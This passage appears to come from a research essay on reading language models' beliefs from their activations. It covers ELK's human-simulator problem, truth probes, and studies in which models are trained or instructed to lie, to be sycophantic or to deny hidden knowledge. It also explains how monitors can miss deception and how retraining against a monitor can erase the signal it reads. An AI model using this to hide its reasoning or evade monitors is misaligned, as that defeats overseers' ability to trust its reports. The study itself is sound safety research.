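Restricting the maps requires an assumption about how networks arrange information. Suppose one network stores two numbers, x and y, as (x, y), and another stores them as (x + y, y). The second network's output layer can recover x by subtracting the second unit from the first, so both networks output x and y, and x has the same causes and the same final effects in both.

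Now we try to swap x alone. The base input has x = 1 and y = 1, and the source has x = 5 and y = 2. In the first network, we replace the first unit and get (5, 1), which is correct. The second network stores the base as (2, 1) and the source as (7, 2). We want x = 5 and y = 1, which it would store as (6, 1). To get there from (2, 1), we have to move horizontally, so the horizontal direction is the only one we could swap. But the source's horizontal coordinate is 7, because it includes the source's y. The swap gives (7, 1), and the network outputs x = 6.

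A rotation can't solve this, because it can separate x from y only if the network stores them in perpendicular directions, and here the directions are 45 degrees apart. A researcher who allowed only rotations would conclude that the first network has a separate variable for x and the second doesn't. Angles between activation vectors are part of similarity geometry, so this version of the causal-role test partly depends on similarity geometry, which it was supposed not to use.

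If we allow every invertible linear map, the map that turns (x + y, y) into (x, y) gives the right swap, and angles stop mattering. But we still assume that each variable occupies a straight line or a flat subspace rather than a curved surface. Sun and Toneva define a representation using only linear maps that can't enlarge a vector, so how strongly a network represents something matters again, as it does for CKA.

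I think the best argument for restricting the maps to linear ones is that a network's next layer usually begins with a linear map. The next layer can read a variable in a single step if it lies along a direction, whereas a variable that only an eight-layer map can extract may have been computed by the map and never by the network. The argument isn't conclusive, because a network has many later layers and could use them to unpack something complicated.

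The causal-role test still differs from the similarity test, because a swap restricted to rotations distinguishes networks A and B. But a claim that two networks share a variable is incomplete until we specify which maps are allowed. For example, Grant's networks for different counting tasks couldn't exchange numbers perfectly through a rotation with an overall scale. A flexible non-linear map might have made the exchange perfect, but it might also have done so for a network that had never learned to count.

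## What a readout of a model's beliefs requires

A belief readout is an alignment map that turns a model's activations into a report of what the model takes to be true. It should match the model's beliefs even when they are wrong, so agreement with the facts isn't quite the right standard for judging it. Suppose a model is right about 90% of the true-or-false statements in a test. A perfect readout would agree with the facts on only 90% of them. A probe that agreed with the facts on 97% would be a better source of facts, but it would misreport the model's beliefs about at least 7% of the statements.

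Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, make a similar distinction between truthful and honest answers. If Y is what we ask about and o is everything the system observes, the honest answer is the value y that maximizes P(Y = y | o) under the system's own model of the world. If a weather-reporting system has a jammed wind gauge and no sign of the fault, "no wind" may be its honest answer in a gale. The two kinds of answer coincide when the system is capable enough and has enough evidence to work out the truth.

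### What counts as a belief

Carrying information isn't enough for belief. *Are Language Models Rational?* (Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, 2024) shows this with the example of tracks in the snow, which carry information about the local wildlife even though the snow doesn't believe anything. Carrying information is also a very easy condition to meet. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) argues that, under a mild assumption, a language model's vectors for a sentence hold as much information about a linguistic property as the sentence itself.

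*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) proposes four criteria that an internal representation should meet before we treat it as a belief. A representation can meet each criterion to a greater or lesser degree.

The first requirement is accuracy. The readout should mostly match the facts on statements we expect the model to know about, since true beliefs are supposed to help explain why the model does well. Someone interpreting an unknown language similarly assumes that its speakers are usually right about whether it is raining. But we can test accuracy only on settled questions, where many other properties coincide with truth. A probe that detects "true and easy to verify online" or "accepted by scientists" might get the same score as one that detects truth. Herrmann and Levinstein had earlier found that some accurate probes failed once the test included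 negated sentences.

Coherence, the second criterion, means that the reported beliefs should roughly obey the rules of logic and probability. They should also stay the same when we rephrase a sentence, and extend to combined sentences such as "Paris is in France and Proust was French". We can test this without knowing the answers. Nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but a coherent system shouldn't give a high probability to both "even" and "odd". This criterion's weakness is that a false picture of the world can be perfectly coherent, since "true in the world of this novel" obeys the same logical rules as "true".

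The third criterion is uniformity, which requires the same decoding method to work for different subjects, such as the locations of cities and the sizes of numbers. Herrmann and Levinstein include it largely for practical reasons. A model might track truth in a different way for every subject, but we would then have no way to read its beliefs about a new one.

The last requirement is use, which means that the model's representation of a belief must affect what it does. Suppose a model is choosing what someone should take out in the rain, and an experimenter changes its representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" from true to false. If the model was using this belief, it might recommend a newspaper instead of an umbrella. Use is hard to test in general because what a model does with a belief depends on its aims. For example, an honest model and a deceptive one would both do better with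 accurate beliefs, but they would give opposite answers.

Harding's *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* gives three criteria for representations of linguistic properties: information, use and misrepresentation. The information criterion requires only a successful probe. To test use, we remove the information, leave everything else unchanged, and see whether performance gets worse in the way we would expect. Suppose a model gives 99% probability to "is" and 1% to "are" after a singular subject. If we remove the information about number, the two probabilities should move towards 50%. If the model switches to "was" instead, we have probably disturbed its representation of tense.

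We don't know how the later layers decode the information, so Harding uses probes as stand-ins for them. These probes should decode the property successfully, be as small as possible, and perhaps be linear. An intervention counts as removing a property if it makes every such probe for that property less certain, while probes for all other properties keep their predictions. No one can check every probe and every property, so Harding treats this as an ideal that experiments can approach.

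The misrepresentation criterion requires that a representation could be wrong. Suppose a model rejects the sentence "John danced waltzes across the room" because it represents "waltzes" as a verb. Changing that representation to a noun should make the model more likely to accept the sentence. Herrmann and Levinstein think truth doesn't need a separate misrepresentation criterion, since any representation of truth can give a statement the wrong value. *Representation in large language models* (2025) also rejects the criterion, and objects that making representation relative to a task, as Harding does, limits what it can explain. But the possibility of error matters a great deal for a belief readout, because a false belief may be what we most need it to find. As *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) explains, on Fred Dretske's account a state can carry the information that something is true only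 if it is true. A false belief therefore can't be information in that sense.

Hofweber and colleagues add the requirement that a belief must have the function of representing the world truly. If I'm not the head chef of a restaurant, I make a mistake by believing that I am, but not by imagining it. The internal states of a model trained only to predict text succeed when they help to predict text, even if they represent the world falsely. Hofweber and colleagues therefore argue that these states are not beliefs, but that further training for truthful answers could turn them into beliefs. On this view, two models with identical weights might differ in whether they have beliefs because they were trained differently, and neither similarity geometry nor causal role would show the difference. The difference probably doesn't matter for predicting what a model will do.

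### Four jobs for a readout

Which of these criteria a readout has to meet depends on what we want to do with it.

| Job | What similarity geometry supplies | What causal role supplies | What neither supplies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting that information about a claim is present | Whether statements fall into groups that might match true and false | Little that a probe doesn't already show | Known answers to check the groups against |
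| Predicting what the model will do because of its estimate | Which statements the model might treat alike | What changes when the estimate changes | The model's aims in a new situation |
| Carrying a readout to another model or domain | A way to line up the two sets of activations | A check that the readout's variable has the same effects in both | Assurance about domains nobody has tested |
| Answering questions people can't check | A guess based on similar questions that people can check | Whether the model relies on the variable | Proof that the variable tracks the world and not people's opinions of it |

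Herrmann and Levinstein discuss a model that interviews job applicants and recommends whom to hire. If the employer wants to know whether the model has information about each applicant's race, a probe that predicts race from the activations is enough, even if the information doesn't affect the recommendations.

To find out whether race affects the recommendations, the employer has to change the model's estimate and see whether the recommendation changes. Asking the model may not help. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, trained a model to reply as if it knew that the user was a woman, but to deny knowing this when asked. A readout of the denial would not help predict the other replies. The most effective techniques in their tests supplied the opening words of a reply and let the model continue, so reading activations isn't always the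 best way to uncover such knowledge.

If the employer then replaces the model with a newer one, rotating one model's activations to line up with the other's may help find the corresponding direction. The employer would still need to repeat the intervention, because the new model might contain the same information but use it differently. A single model might also use the information differently for nursing applicants than for engineering applicants.

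The hardest task is to learn something from the model that the employer can't check, such as whether a rejected applicant would have done well. The employer can test the readout directly only on people who were hired.

### Which side is "true"?

Suppose a layer has two units. The first is 1 for statements the model takes to be true and −1 for statements it takes to be false. The second is 3 for statements about cities and −3 for statements about numbers.

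| Statement | Activation vector | After reflection |
|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | (1, 3) | (−1, 3) |
| Paris is in Spain | (−1, 3) | (1, 3) |
| Seven is larger than two | (1, −3) | (−1, −3) |
| Two is larger than seven | (−1, −3) | (1, −3) |

The two statements about Paris are 2 units apart both before and after the reflection, and the other distances don't change either. If u is a vector of length 1 along the truth direction, the reflection is R = I − 2uuᵀ, and:

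RᵀR = I − 4uuᵀ + 4u(uᵀu)uᵀ = I

R is therefore an orthogonal transformation, so it preserves every distance for any number of dimensions and any arrangement of points. If the later layers are unchanged and output "yes" when the first unit is positive, the reflected model outputs "yes" when asked whether Paris is in Spain, even though its similarity geometry is identical to that of the original model, which answers correctly.

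Contrast-consistent search (CCS), an early method for finding truth directions without labels, has a similar ambiguity. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, took a set of questions and wrote each one out twice, once with the answer "Yes" and once with "No". They trained a probe to give the two versions probabilities p⁺ and p⁻ that make this loss small:

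(p⁺ + p⁻ − 1)² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term is small when the probabilities add up to 1, and the second is small when one of them is close to 0. If p⁺ is 0.9 and p⁻ is 0.1, the loss is 0.01. Swapping the two probabilities gives the same loss, so training can't determine which end of the probe's scale means "true". In their evaluations, Burns and colleagues tried both labellings and reported the better accuracy.

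A few facts with known answers can show which side is true and which is false. If the model is right about 80% of simple facts and its errors are independent, labelling the sides by a majority vote over five facts will be correct about 94% of the time. But labels based on one subject may be wrong for another. Herrmann and Levinstein note that a model could store truth along the same direction for two subjects but with opposite signs, which they count as two different decoding methods. If cities and chemistry were two such subjects, labels based on facts about cities would be wrong for chemistry.

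Interventions can also show which side represents "true". If moving a model's representation of "it is raining" towards one side makes the model recommend an umbrella, it probably treats that side as true. This is better evidence than whether the model outputs "true", because a lying model would output the opposite of what it believes.

Burns and colleagues mention a third possibility, using conjunctions, which needs no known answers. We join one statement from each side with "and". One of the two is false, so the conjunction is false, and whichever side the readout puts it on is the "false" side. Negation can't tell us which side is which, because it swaps true and false, and so looks the same when we swap the labels. The test works only if the readout also applies to conjunctions, as Herrmann and Levinstein's coherence criterion requires.

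Even when we know which side is which, the probe may have found something other than truth. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, prove that any way of dividing the questions into two groups can achieve the lowest possible CCS loss. If p⁺ = 1 and p⁻ = 0 for one group and the reverse for the other, both terms of the loss are zero, even if the groups are based on whether the question contains the letter k. The proof doesn't show that a linear probe could express every such division, or that training would find it. Adding more rules of logic would exclude many arbitrary divisions, but Farquhar and colleagues expect that the beliefs of a person or character the model is simulating would still satisfy them.

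### The direct translator and the human simulator

In the diamond-in-the-vault example, Christiano and colleagues imagine adding a "reporter" to the system that predicts the camera's video. People train the reporter on scenes simple enough for them to know what happened. They hope for a direct translator, which finds the system's own variables for where things are and translates them into an answer about the diamond. But they might get a human simulator, which takes the predicted video and works out what a person watching it would conclude.

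If people label every training scene correctly, the two reporters give identical answers in training and differ later, when a thief fools the camera. If people mislabel some scenes, the human simulator does better in training because it reproduces their mistakes.

We can't exclude the human simulator just by requiring that the model use the variable we read. Suppose a chatbot trained on people's ratings has a variable for whether a rater would accept a statement. If an experimenter changes this variable from "no" to "yes", the chatbot starts asserting the statement, just as it would if its belief had been changed. On questions people can check, the variable is also accurate, reasonably coherent and perhaps uniform across subjects. It could therefore do well on all four of Herrmann and Levinstein's criteria in every test we can run, even though we would learn only our own opinions by reading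 it.

Causes and effects may distinguish the chatbot's belief from the rater's opinion. If the chatbot also controls a bridge, its belief about whether the bridge will hold should affect whether it sends a lorry across, while the rater's opinion might affect only what it says. To use this test, we need to know what the system would do if it believed the bridge was safe, which is easy to work out for a lorry on a bridge but much harder for a plan that no one understands.

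Christiano and colleagues considered changing the training to favour the direct translator. One idea was to penalise complexity, since a human simulator has to contain a model of how people reason. But if the system's own model of the world is very large or very different from ours, the direct translator could be more complex than the human simulator.

Another idea was to penalise reporters that rely on variables the system computes late. The human simulator seems to need the finished video, while the diamond's location should be available earlier. Christiano and colleagues found a counterexample in which a robber first tampers with the camera and will take the diamond only if no one can notice. As soon as the tampering succeeds, the system can predict that people will think the diamond is safe, but it may not yet have computed whether the robber will take it. A reporter penalised for using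 late variables could learn to answer "safe" at this point.

We might also reward reporters whose answers are sensitive to the system's internal state. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describe how a reporter could get this reward without translating anything. It could use the internal state as a source of random numbers for choosing among the situations a person would consider possible after watching the video. Changing the internal state would then change the answer, although the answer would have nothing to do with what the state represents.

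Friedl and colleagues prove a more general limit on training that depends only on a system's behaviour and does not favour any system over others that perform equally well. Such training may produce a system that simulates the evaluator even if the evaluator makes no mistakes in training, provided that the evaluator would make mistakes elsewhere. For example, an engineer might correctly label every program in a training set but miss a subtle fault in a later one. The questions "Is this program correct?" and "Would the engineer call it correct?" then have the same answers throughout training. If the evaluator makes mistakes in training that the system can learn to predict, every optimal system will simulate the evaluator.

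The theorem doesn't show that honest systems are impossible or even unlikely. It also doesn't cover feedback based on internal states, which Friedl and colleagues suggest for further research. They assume that the system and its developers describe the world with the same variables, which sets aside the problem of ontology identification.

Two other recent proposals train the model itself to report what it knows. *Split Personality Training* (2026) trains an alternate persona within the model, which can draw directly on the model's internal states. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) trains a model under evaluators of varying quality and tells it how good each one is, so that users can later ask for the answer an ideal evaluator would accept. This encourages the model to distinguish what a poor evaluator would accept from what a better one would accept. But no one can supply examples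 from an ideal evaluator, so the model has to extrapolate, and it could do so in more than one way.

### When a translation must exist

If an AI system and a person divide up the world differently, the system may have no variable that corresponds to "the diamond". Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, give a condition under which one observer's variable is guaranteed to be a function of another's. They call the observers Alice and Bob. Both give the same probabilities to two observations, X₁ and X₂, but they may explain them with different hidden variables, or latents. Each observer's latent has to account for the whole connection between X₁ and X₂. Alice's latent Λ is natural if:

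P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) · P(X₂ | Λ)

Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂)

The first condition, mediation, means that once we know Λ, learning X₁ gives us no further information about X₂. The second, redundancy, means we can work out Λ from either observation alone. In a container of gas at a steady temperature, we can estimate the temperature from any moderately large region. Once we know it, the detailed motion of the molecules in one region gives us almost no information about the molecules in a distant region. Temperature is therefore approximately a natural latent for the two regions.

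If Alice's latent Λ is natural, Bob's latent must contain all the information in Λ. Each observation alone reveals Λ, so Λ is part of what the observations have in common, and Bob's latent has to account for all of that. No weaker condition on Λ would guarantee that Bob's latent contains it. Bob could use X₁ itself as his latent, since nothing in X₁ is left to explain once we know X₁. Λ is then a function of Bob's latent only if X₁ determines Λ, and the same argument applies to X₂.

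The result also holds approximately. Suppose Carol tosses a coin 1,000 times, notes which side came up more often, and then does the same again. If every bias was equally likely to begin with, seeing the second batch leaves an average uncertainty of 0.058 bits about which side came up more often in the first, compared with 1 bit for a single fair toss. The theorem then guarantees that knowing the coin's bias would leave an average uncertainty of at most about 0.12 bits about the same thing.

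In the vault example, we can suppose that a scale and a heat sensor each reveal whether the diamond is there, and that nothing else connects their readings. Any system that assigns these readings the same probabilities as we do, and explains how they are connected, must then have variables from which we could compute whether the diamond is there. This would give us a reason to expect a translation even if the system's model of the world is nothing like ours.

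But the approximate guarantee is weakest when someone tampers with the sensors. Suppose one in every 1,000 apparent diamonds is a fake good enough to fool both. The readings then leave only about 0.011 bits of uncertainty about whether an apparent diamond is real, so the condition seems to hold almost perfectly. A variable for "the sensors will show a diamond" would fit nearly as well as one for the diamond itself, although the two differ in every case of successful tampering. An AI system that can foresee the tampering would also disagree with us about what the sensors will show, which breaks the assumption that both observers make the same predictions.

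The theorem guarantees that a translation exists, but Wentworth and Lorell don't claim to have a method for finding it. The translation could be a very complicated function, and we would still have to find out which of the system's variables it uses.

### What we can test in people

To tell whether a model has a person's concept, we also need to know how the concept works in the person. Similarity judgements are easy to collect, and the vision experiments drew on millions of odd-one-out choices. Causal role is much harder to study in people. Magnetic stimulation from outside the skull, for example, affects a whole patch of the brain, and no one knows how to replace a person's estimate of where a diamond is without changing anything else.

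Researchers can still tell people something new and record which of their other judgements change, as in the proposed test with the sea anemone. This gives some evidence of a concept's causal role, but the new information may also change other beliefs, such as how much people trust what they see. We can't check Harding's requirement that everything else stay the same.

Payments can elicit a person's confidence quite precisely. Suppose we ask someone for the probability x that a statement is true, and pay them 1 − (1 − x)² dollars if it is and 1 − x² dollars if it isn't. If their actual confidence is c, they expect to receive:

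c(1 − (1 − x)²) + (1 − c)(1 − x²)

Suppose we pay someone 1 − (1 − x)² dollars if a statement is true and 1 − x² dollars if it is false, where x is the probability they report. If their actual confidence is c, the derivative of their expected payment with respect to x is 2(c − x), so they do best by reporting x = c. Someone who is 70% confident expects 79 cents for reporting 0.7 but only 70 cents for reporting certainty. This works if the person cares about the expected payment, and only for statements that we can eventually check. Herrmann and Levinstein point out that we can't pay a language model, and that it might not care if we could.

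They also point out that we can observe a wide variety of human behaviour but, until recently, have had little access to people's internal states. With language models, we can inspect and change every activation, but we have less behaviour from which to infer what they want. A comparison between a person and a model will therefore usually combine a detailed causal test of the model with a rougher, indirect test of the person.

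### When a correlation is enough

Someone who only wants to monitor a model may reasonably object that most of this is unnecessary. A probe that reliably warns when a model is about to assert something it has marked as false would be useful whether or not the probe had found a belief. Herrmann and Levinstein accept the related point that we can sometimes trust an AI system without examining its internal states, for example if it gives reliable estimates of its own uncertainty.

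This seems right when we can test the monitor on cases like those it will be used on. A bank that uses a model to answer questions about its accounts could check thousands of the monitor's warnings against its records. If the monitor works, the bank doesn't need to know why, and it will find out if the monitor stops working.

The objection is weaker when we can't check the answers. A monitor that tracks what people would conclude could be right in every case we can check and still give no warning when a model successfully deceives us. More tests on cases we can check wouldn't reveal the problem.

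Training can also break a correlation that used to be reliable. Suppose developers keep retraining a model until the monitor stops giving warnings. If the monitor reads information the model doesn't use, training can remove that information without making the model worse at its task or more honest. If the monitor reads a variable the model needs, removing it should hurt the model's performance, although the model might learn to store the variable somewhere else.

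## What experiments on truth probes show

Several studies from 2026 compared the directions that truth probes find in a language model, then changed the model's activations along those directions. They give evidence about both the geometry and the causal role of the same variable. Most measure a probe's success by AUROC, the chance that the probe scores a randomly chosen true statement above a randomly chosen false one. Guessing gives 0.5, and a value near 0 means the probe nearly always scores false statements above true ones.

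### Predicting where a probe will work

In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) tested when truth probes work on subjects that weren't in their training data. They trained probes on Llama-3.3-70B's activations for true and false statements of five kinds: definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction and ethics. Each probe had an AUROC above 0.95 on new statements of the kind it was trained on, and the probes also worked well on the other kinds.

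They then tried two harder sets. In one, they asked the model science questions, then asked again after adding a biography of an expert who favoured a particular answer. If the model switched to the expert's answer, they counted the reply as a sycophantic lie. In the other, they told the model to pretend to be a dishonest person, and counted true statements as lies because these broke the instruction. Probes trained on the ordinary kinds of truth had an AUROC of only about 0.55 on both sets. The failure on sycophantic lies is more worrying, because the dishonest persona is an odd test of a belief readout. A model that makes a true statement under that persona hasn't said anything it takes to be false.

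A probe trained on all the sets together did well on each one. So one direction works across all these cases, though probes trained on ordinary truths don't find it.

Ying and colleagues wanted to predict these successes and failures from the angle between two probes' weight vectors, w_A and w_B. The ordinary cosine of that angle did this only moderately well (R² = 0.56). A weighted version did it almost perfectly (R² = 0.98):

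cos_Σ(w_A, w_B) = w_AᵀΣw_B / √(w_AᵀΣw_A · w_BᵀΣw_B)

Here Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations in the test data, which describes how much they vary along each direction. Suppose the first coordinate has a variance of 100, the second has a variance of 1, and the two are uncorrelated. Probes with weights (1, 3) and (1, −3) have an ordinary cosine of (1 − 9)/10 = −0.8, so they seem to point in nearly opposite directions. Their weighted cosine is (100 − 9)/(100 + 9), or about 0.83, because they have the same weight on the coordinate that varies a lot and opposite weights on the one that hardly varies. The weighting matters a great deal in Llama, where the activations have 8,192 coordinates but vary mostly along fewer than 100 directions.

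The weighted cosine is the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data, which helps explain the result. If a probe trained on logic is almost perfect on logic, any other probe whose scores correlate strongly with it will also do well there. But to compute the correlation, we need a probe that already works in the new domain, so we need some statements there whose truth we know. We therefore can't use the formula to predict whether a probe will work on questions that nobody can check.

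### General directions and specific ones

To see whether the model uses these directions, Ying and colleagues first separated general directions from specific ones. They trained a probe on every kind of truth at once, removed its direction from the activations, trained another probe on what was left, and repeated this several times. They then removed directions that only some kinds shared and trained probes on one kind at a time. These probes still worked on their own kind of truth but performed close to chance on the others.

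The steering experiment used a smaller model, Llama-8B, and 1,024 factual questions. For each question, the researchers compared the probability of the correct answer with that of a wrong answer of the same type, such as another person's name. Adding a domain-specific direction to the model's activations raised the logarithm of the correct-to-wrong probability ratio by 0.05 on average, while adding the general direction lowered it by 0.07. If the correct answer started out four times as likely as the wrong one, the domain-specific direction would make it about 4.2 times as likely, and the general direction about 3.7 times.

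The study supports using geometry to predict where a probe will work, since the relation between two directions predicts this once we account for how the activations vary. It also supports using interventions to find out what a model uses, because the direction that worked best for reading across domains was slightly harmful for steering. Ying and colleagues suggest that this may be because the general direction is a mixture of specific ones, and only the specific ones affect the output.

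The steering evidence is much weaker than the prediction evidence. The effects were small and mostly changed the model's confidence rather than its answer. All the questions were factual, which favoured the directions for factual truth. The domain-specific direction for sycophancy did even more harm than the general one, so the general direction may have failed because it contains something about sycophancy that doesn't help with trivia. The results might differ on questions where a user is pressing for the wrong answer.

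### The features behind a probe

Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, used a sparse autoencoder to examine the components of a single truth direction. A sparse autoencoder is a network trained to rewrite each activation vector as a sum of a few directions, called features, chosen here from a set of 16,384 for one layer of Gemma-2-9B. Gemma had to label factual statements "True" or "False" after being instructed to answer deceptively.

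The researchers ranked the features by how closely each one's direction lined up with the probe's. They then ranked them by the estimated effect of a small change in each feature on the model's preference for "True" over "False". The top 100 in each ranking had only 12 features in common. That is about twenty times the overlap expected by chance, but most of the features closest to the probe weren't among those the output was most sensitive to.

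They then removed features and counted how many answers changed. Removing features that ranked highly on both lists flipped between 13% and 27% of answers, depending on how many they removed. Removing the same number of features that ranked highly only for the probe flipped 6%, and removing random features flipped 1%. The gap narrowed when they chose the features using half the statements and tested them on the other half. Removing shared features then flipped 12.2% of answers, and removing probe-only features flipped 8.5%.

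A further comparison, with 16 features in each set, complicates the message of the title.

| What they removed | Answers flipped | Relative shift in the probe's score |
|---|---|---|
| Features that contribute most to the probe's score | 17.6% | 0.40 |
| Features high on both lists | 12.1% | 0.05 |
| Features closest to the probe's direction | 6.1% | 0.16 |
| Features with the largest estimated effect on the output | 5.4% | 0.06 |
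| Random features | 0.8% | 0.00 |

Tiwari and colleagues chose the features in the first row by how strongly each one is active and how closely it lines up with the probe. They did not use the model's output to choose them, yet removing these features flipped the most answers. Removing the probe's whole direction flipped 18.1%, so in this model the probe had found a direction that matters to the answer. The attempt to identify the important features from angles alone failed, which is the same mistake as using the ordinary cosine in the Llama experiment. A feature can point almost exactly along a probe and still contribute nothing because it is rarely active.

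Removing the features did not make the model honest. Its answers flipped on 90 of the 800 statements, 86 of them from "True" to "False", and the share of correct answers fell from 40% to 33%. The removed features seem to have pushed the model towards answering "True", whether or not that was correct. The experiment covered only one model, one layer and one autoencoder.

### Truth, or the answer the model is about to give

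In *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?*, Long, Fu and colleagues (2025) told models to answer truthfully, told them to answer deceptively, or gave neither instruction. On simple affirmative statements, Gemma-2-9B was right 98% of the time when told to be truthful and 16% when told to deceive. Probes could predict the instructed answer in every condition. Long and colleagues suggest that the factual information survives the instruction to deceive and that later layers produce the opposite word, though they note that their probes can't prove this.

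Within any one condition, the instructed answer is either the truth or its exact opposite. A probe that predicts one also predicts the other, with its labels swapped if the two are opposites, so we can't tell which it found. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) shows how badly this can mislead us, using a game in which a model learns a secret bit, 0 or 1, from its prompt. The model is instructed to report the bit truthfully to an ally and the opposite to a rival. The prompt also randomly assigns a letter to each answer, so the truth doesn't always go with the same letter.

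If we train a truth probe only on conversations with allies, the true answer and the prescribed answer are the same on every example. Jayabahu trained Gemma-2-9B with rewards until it lied to rivals every time, then tested such a probe on conversations with rivals. The probe's AUROC in the final layer was 0.006, but a probe trained on conversations with both allies and rivals had an AUROC of 1.000 on the same activations. The first probe's low score therefore doesn't show that the model had learned to hide the truth.

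A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose a layer has two units with the values t and 3a, where t is the truth and a is the prescribed answer, each either 1 or −1. With allies, a equals t, so every activation vector is (1, 3) or (−1, −3), and a standard probe will have weights proportional to (1, 3). With rivals, a equals −t, and the probe's score is:

1 · t + 3 · (−3t) = −8t

The probe now ranks every case backwards. A probe trained on both kinds of conversation learns to ignore the second unit and ranks the cases correctly. In the early layers of the real models, the two probes mostly pointed in nearly the same direction, but the cosine between them fell to 0.53–0.59 by the final layer. The probe trained only on allies also worked perfectly on rivals at some earlier layers, before the model's answer was fixed.

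The mixed probe was the better truth probe but was worse for steering. In a version of Gemma that followed an instruction to deceive rivals, Jayabahu pushed the activations at layer 32 backwards and forwards along each probe's direction. When the secret bit was 1, the ally-only direction moved the share of truthful answers between 16% and 93%, while the mixed direction moved it only between 37% and 52%. The two-unit example would give this result if the output depends on the second unit, because the ally-only direction changes that unit and the mixed direction doesn't. The experiment doesn't establish that this is what happens in Gemma.

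It also does not show that steering restored honesty. When the secret bit was 0, the model still lied almost every time. At an earlier layer, strong pushes along either direction completely controlled the answer, but they made the model always say 1 or always say 0, whatever the truth was. Steering that always pushes towards the same answer will look like honesty in half the cases and dishonesty in the other half.

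Jayabahu also notes that the mixed probe may be detecting a stored copy of the prompt, because the prompt states the bit. In a harder version, where the model had to work out the bit by comparing two quantities, the mixed probe was at chance through layer 16 and then became perfect, which is hard to explain by copying. But the models lied less reliably in that version. The mixed probe also requires known examples of the model lying, which someone monitoring a new model may not have.

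### Knowledge that doesn't reach the answer

A model can give a wrong answer while the right one is still recoverable from its activations. Davide and Collovà (2026), in *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked*, studied this in Minerva-7B, a model trained on equal amounts of Italian and English text. They presented a false version of each of 25 facts in five ways. When a question presupposed the falsehood, such as by asking for the population of "London, capital of France", the model accepted it for 18 of the 25 facts. When the prompt asserted or suggested the falsehood in other ways, the model accepted it for between one and four.

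For 25 of the model's 29 wrong answers, a method that translates activations into words ranked the correct word among the ten most strongly represented in the later layers. The researchers tried to bring out the correct answer by removing a direction from those layers while the model wrote its reply.

| Direction removed | Answers corrected, out of 25 |
|---|---|
| The false word | 11 |
| The true word | 0 |
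| An unrelated word | 0 |
| A random direction | 0 |
| A probe that detects false premises | 0 |

Removing the false word's direction also made three answers worse. The probe had been right 77% of the time at layer 10, and Davide and Collovà conclude that being able to decode something doesn't give control over the model's output.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the probe, because its accuracy was only about 61% in the later layers, where the experiment removed its direction. It also isn't clear why removing the direction should have helped. If the direction signals that a premise is false, removing it should make the model accept more falsehoods, but the model had already accepted all 25 false premises. A better test would remove the direction when the model resists a falsehood and check whether the resistance disappears.

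The successful intervention also acts on a word more than on a belief. Removing the true word's direction from 116 previously correct answers made the word disappear from 99 of them. The model could still form a sentence, but wrote that the Mona Lisa was painted by an artist "named Italian painter". The 11 corrections show that the model could produce the right answer once the wrong one was harder to produce, but they don't show that any belief changed.

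*Causal Tongue-Tie* (Ding and Zhang, 2026) found a similar gap in questions about cause and effect. Its prompts described imaginary worlds that contradict common sense, such as one in which smoking prevents lung cancer. Across eight models and 80 such questions, a probe recovered the prompt-supported answer at least 96.9% of the time, while the models' own yes-or-no answers were right 35% to 52.5% of the time.

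They then tested whether one of the models, Qwen2.5-7B, used the direction that separates the answers. Each question had a partner with cause and effect reversed, and they measured how much the model's predictions differed between the two. Removing the direction eliminated 96% of this difference on ordinary questions, while removing a random direction had no clear effect. But moving the activations along the same direction barely changed the answers to the questions that contradict common sense. So the direction affected the model's predictions but didn't by itself determine the yes-or-no answer.

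Copying in the whole activation vector from a matched ordinary question did more, correcting 24 of the 42 answers the model had got wrong. That is well above the controls, but an intervention that made the model choose between "Yes" and "No" at random would correct about 21.

The question's format also made a large difference. Qwen2.5-7B was right 26% of the time when asked whether one thing caused another, but 99% of the time when it had to choose between two arrows labelled A and B. The model can clearly use the information for one kind of answer and fail to use it for another, so whether a variable "drives behaviour" may depend on which behaviour we measure.

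### Truth directions that do control answers

Other experiments found directions that work for both reading and steering. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) studies a direction that separates correct from incorrect answers to TruthfulQA, a set of questions that tend to elicit common misconceptions. Steering along this direction changed the models' output, and removing it showed that the output depended on it. The study also used distributed alignment search to swap activations between correct and incorrect answers. The swaps had the greatest effect with one to five dimensions, and in four of five models the effect was weaker with 32.

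*The Confidence Manifold* distinguishes between the conclusions these interventions support. If steering works, the direction can influence the output, but other directions may too. Only the swaps put a limit on how many dimensions the effect needs.

Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma (2026) report in *How Context Shapes Truth* that steering along truth directions reliably flipped the outputs of the language models they studied. They found each direction by asking a model to support a statement and then to refute it, and subtracting the activations for the false reply from those for the true one. For any single statement, that difference also contains the model's plan to support or refute. The steering result is therefore good evidence that these directions control the answer, but weaker evidence that they represent truth separately from it. Jayabahu's ally-only probe, the better of the two for steering,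 had the same ambiguity.

### Carrying a direction to a new setting or model

A direction that works in one setting may fail in another, even in the same model. Adarsh and colleagues compared truth directions for the same statements with and without a relevant passage in the prompt. The two directions were almost perpendicular in the early layers and more similar in the middle layers, but they never coincided. Passages that contradicted what the model had learned in training changed the direction more than passages that agreed with it.

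Training a new probe for each setting can also give misleading results. Jayabahu gave Llama-3.1-8B a series of differently worded instructions and trained a separate ally-only probe for each. Their AUROCs on rivals ranged from 0.080 to 1.000, suggesting that some wordings had reversed the model's representation of the truth. With one fixed probe for all the wordings, the range was 0.875 to 1.000. For one wording, the new and fixed probes were both perfect on allies but scored 0.080 and 0.986, respectively, on rivals. But a fixed probe can fail too: a mixed probe trained on stated bits fell as low as 0.282 when the model had to infer the bit, although a new probe could read the inferred bit perfectly.

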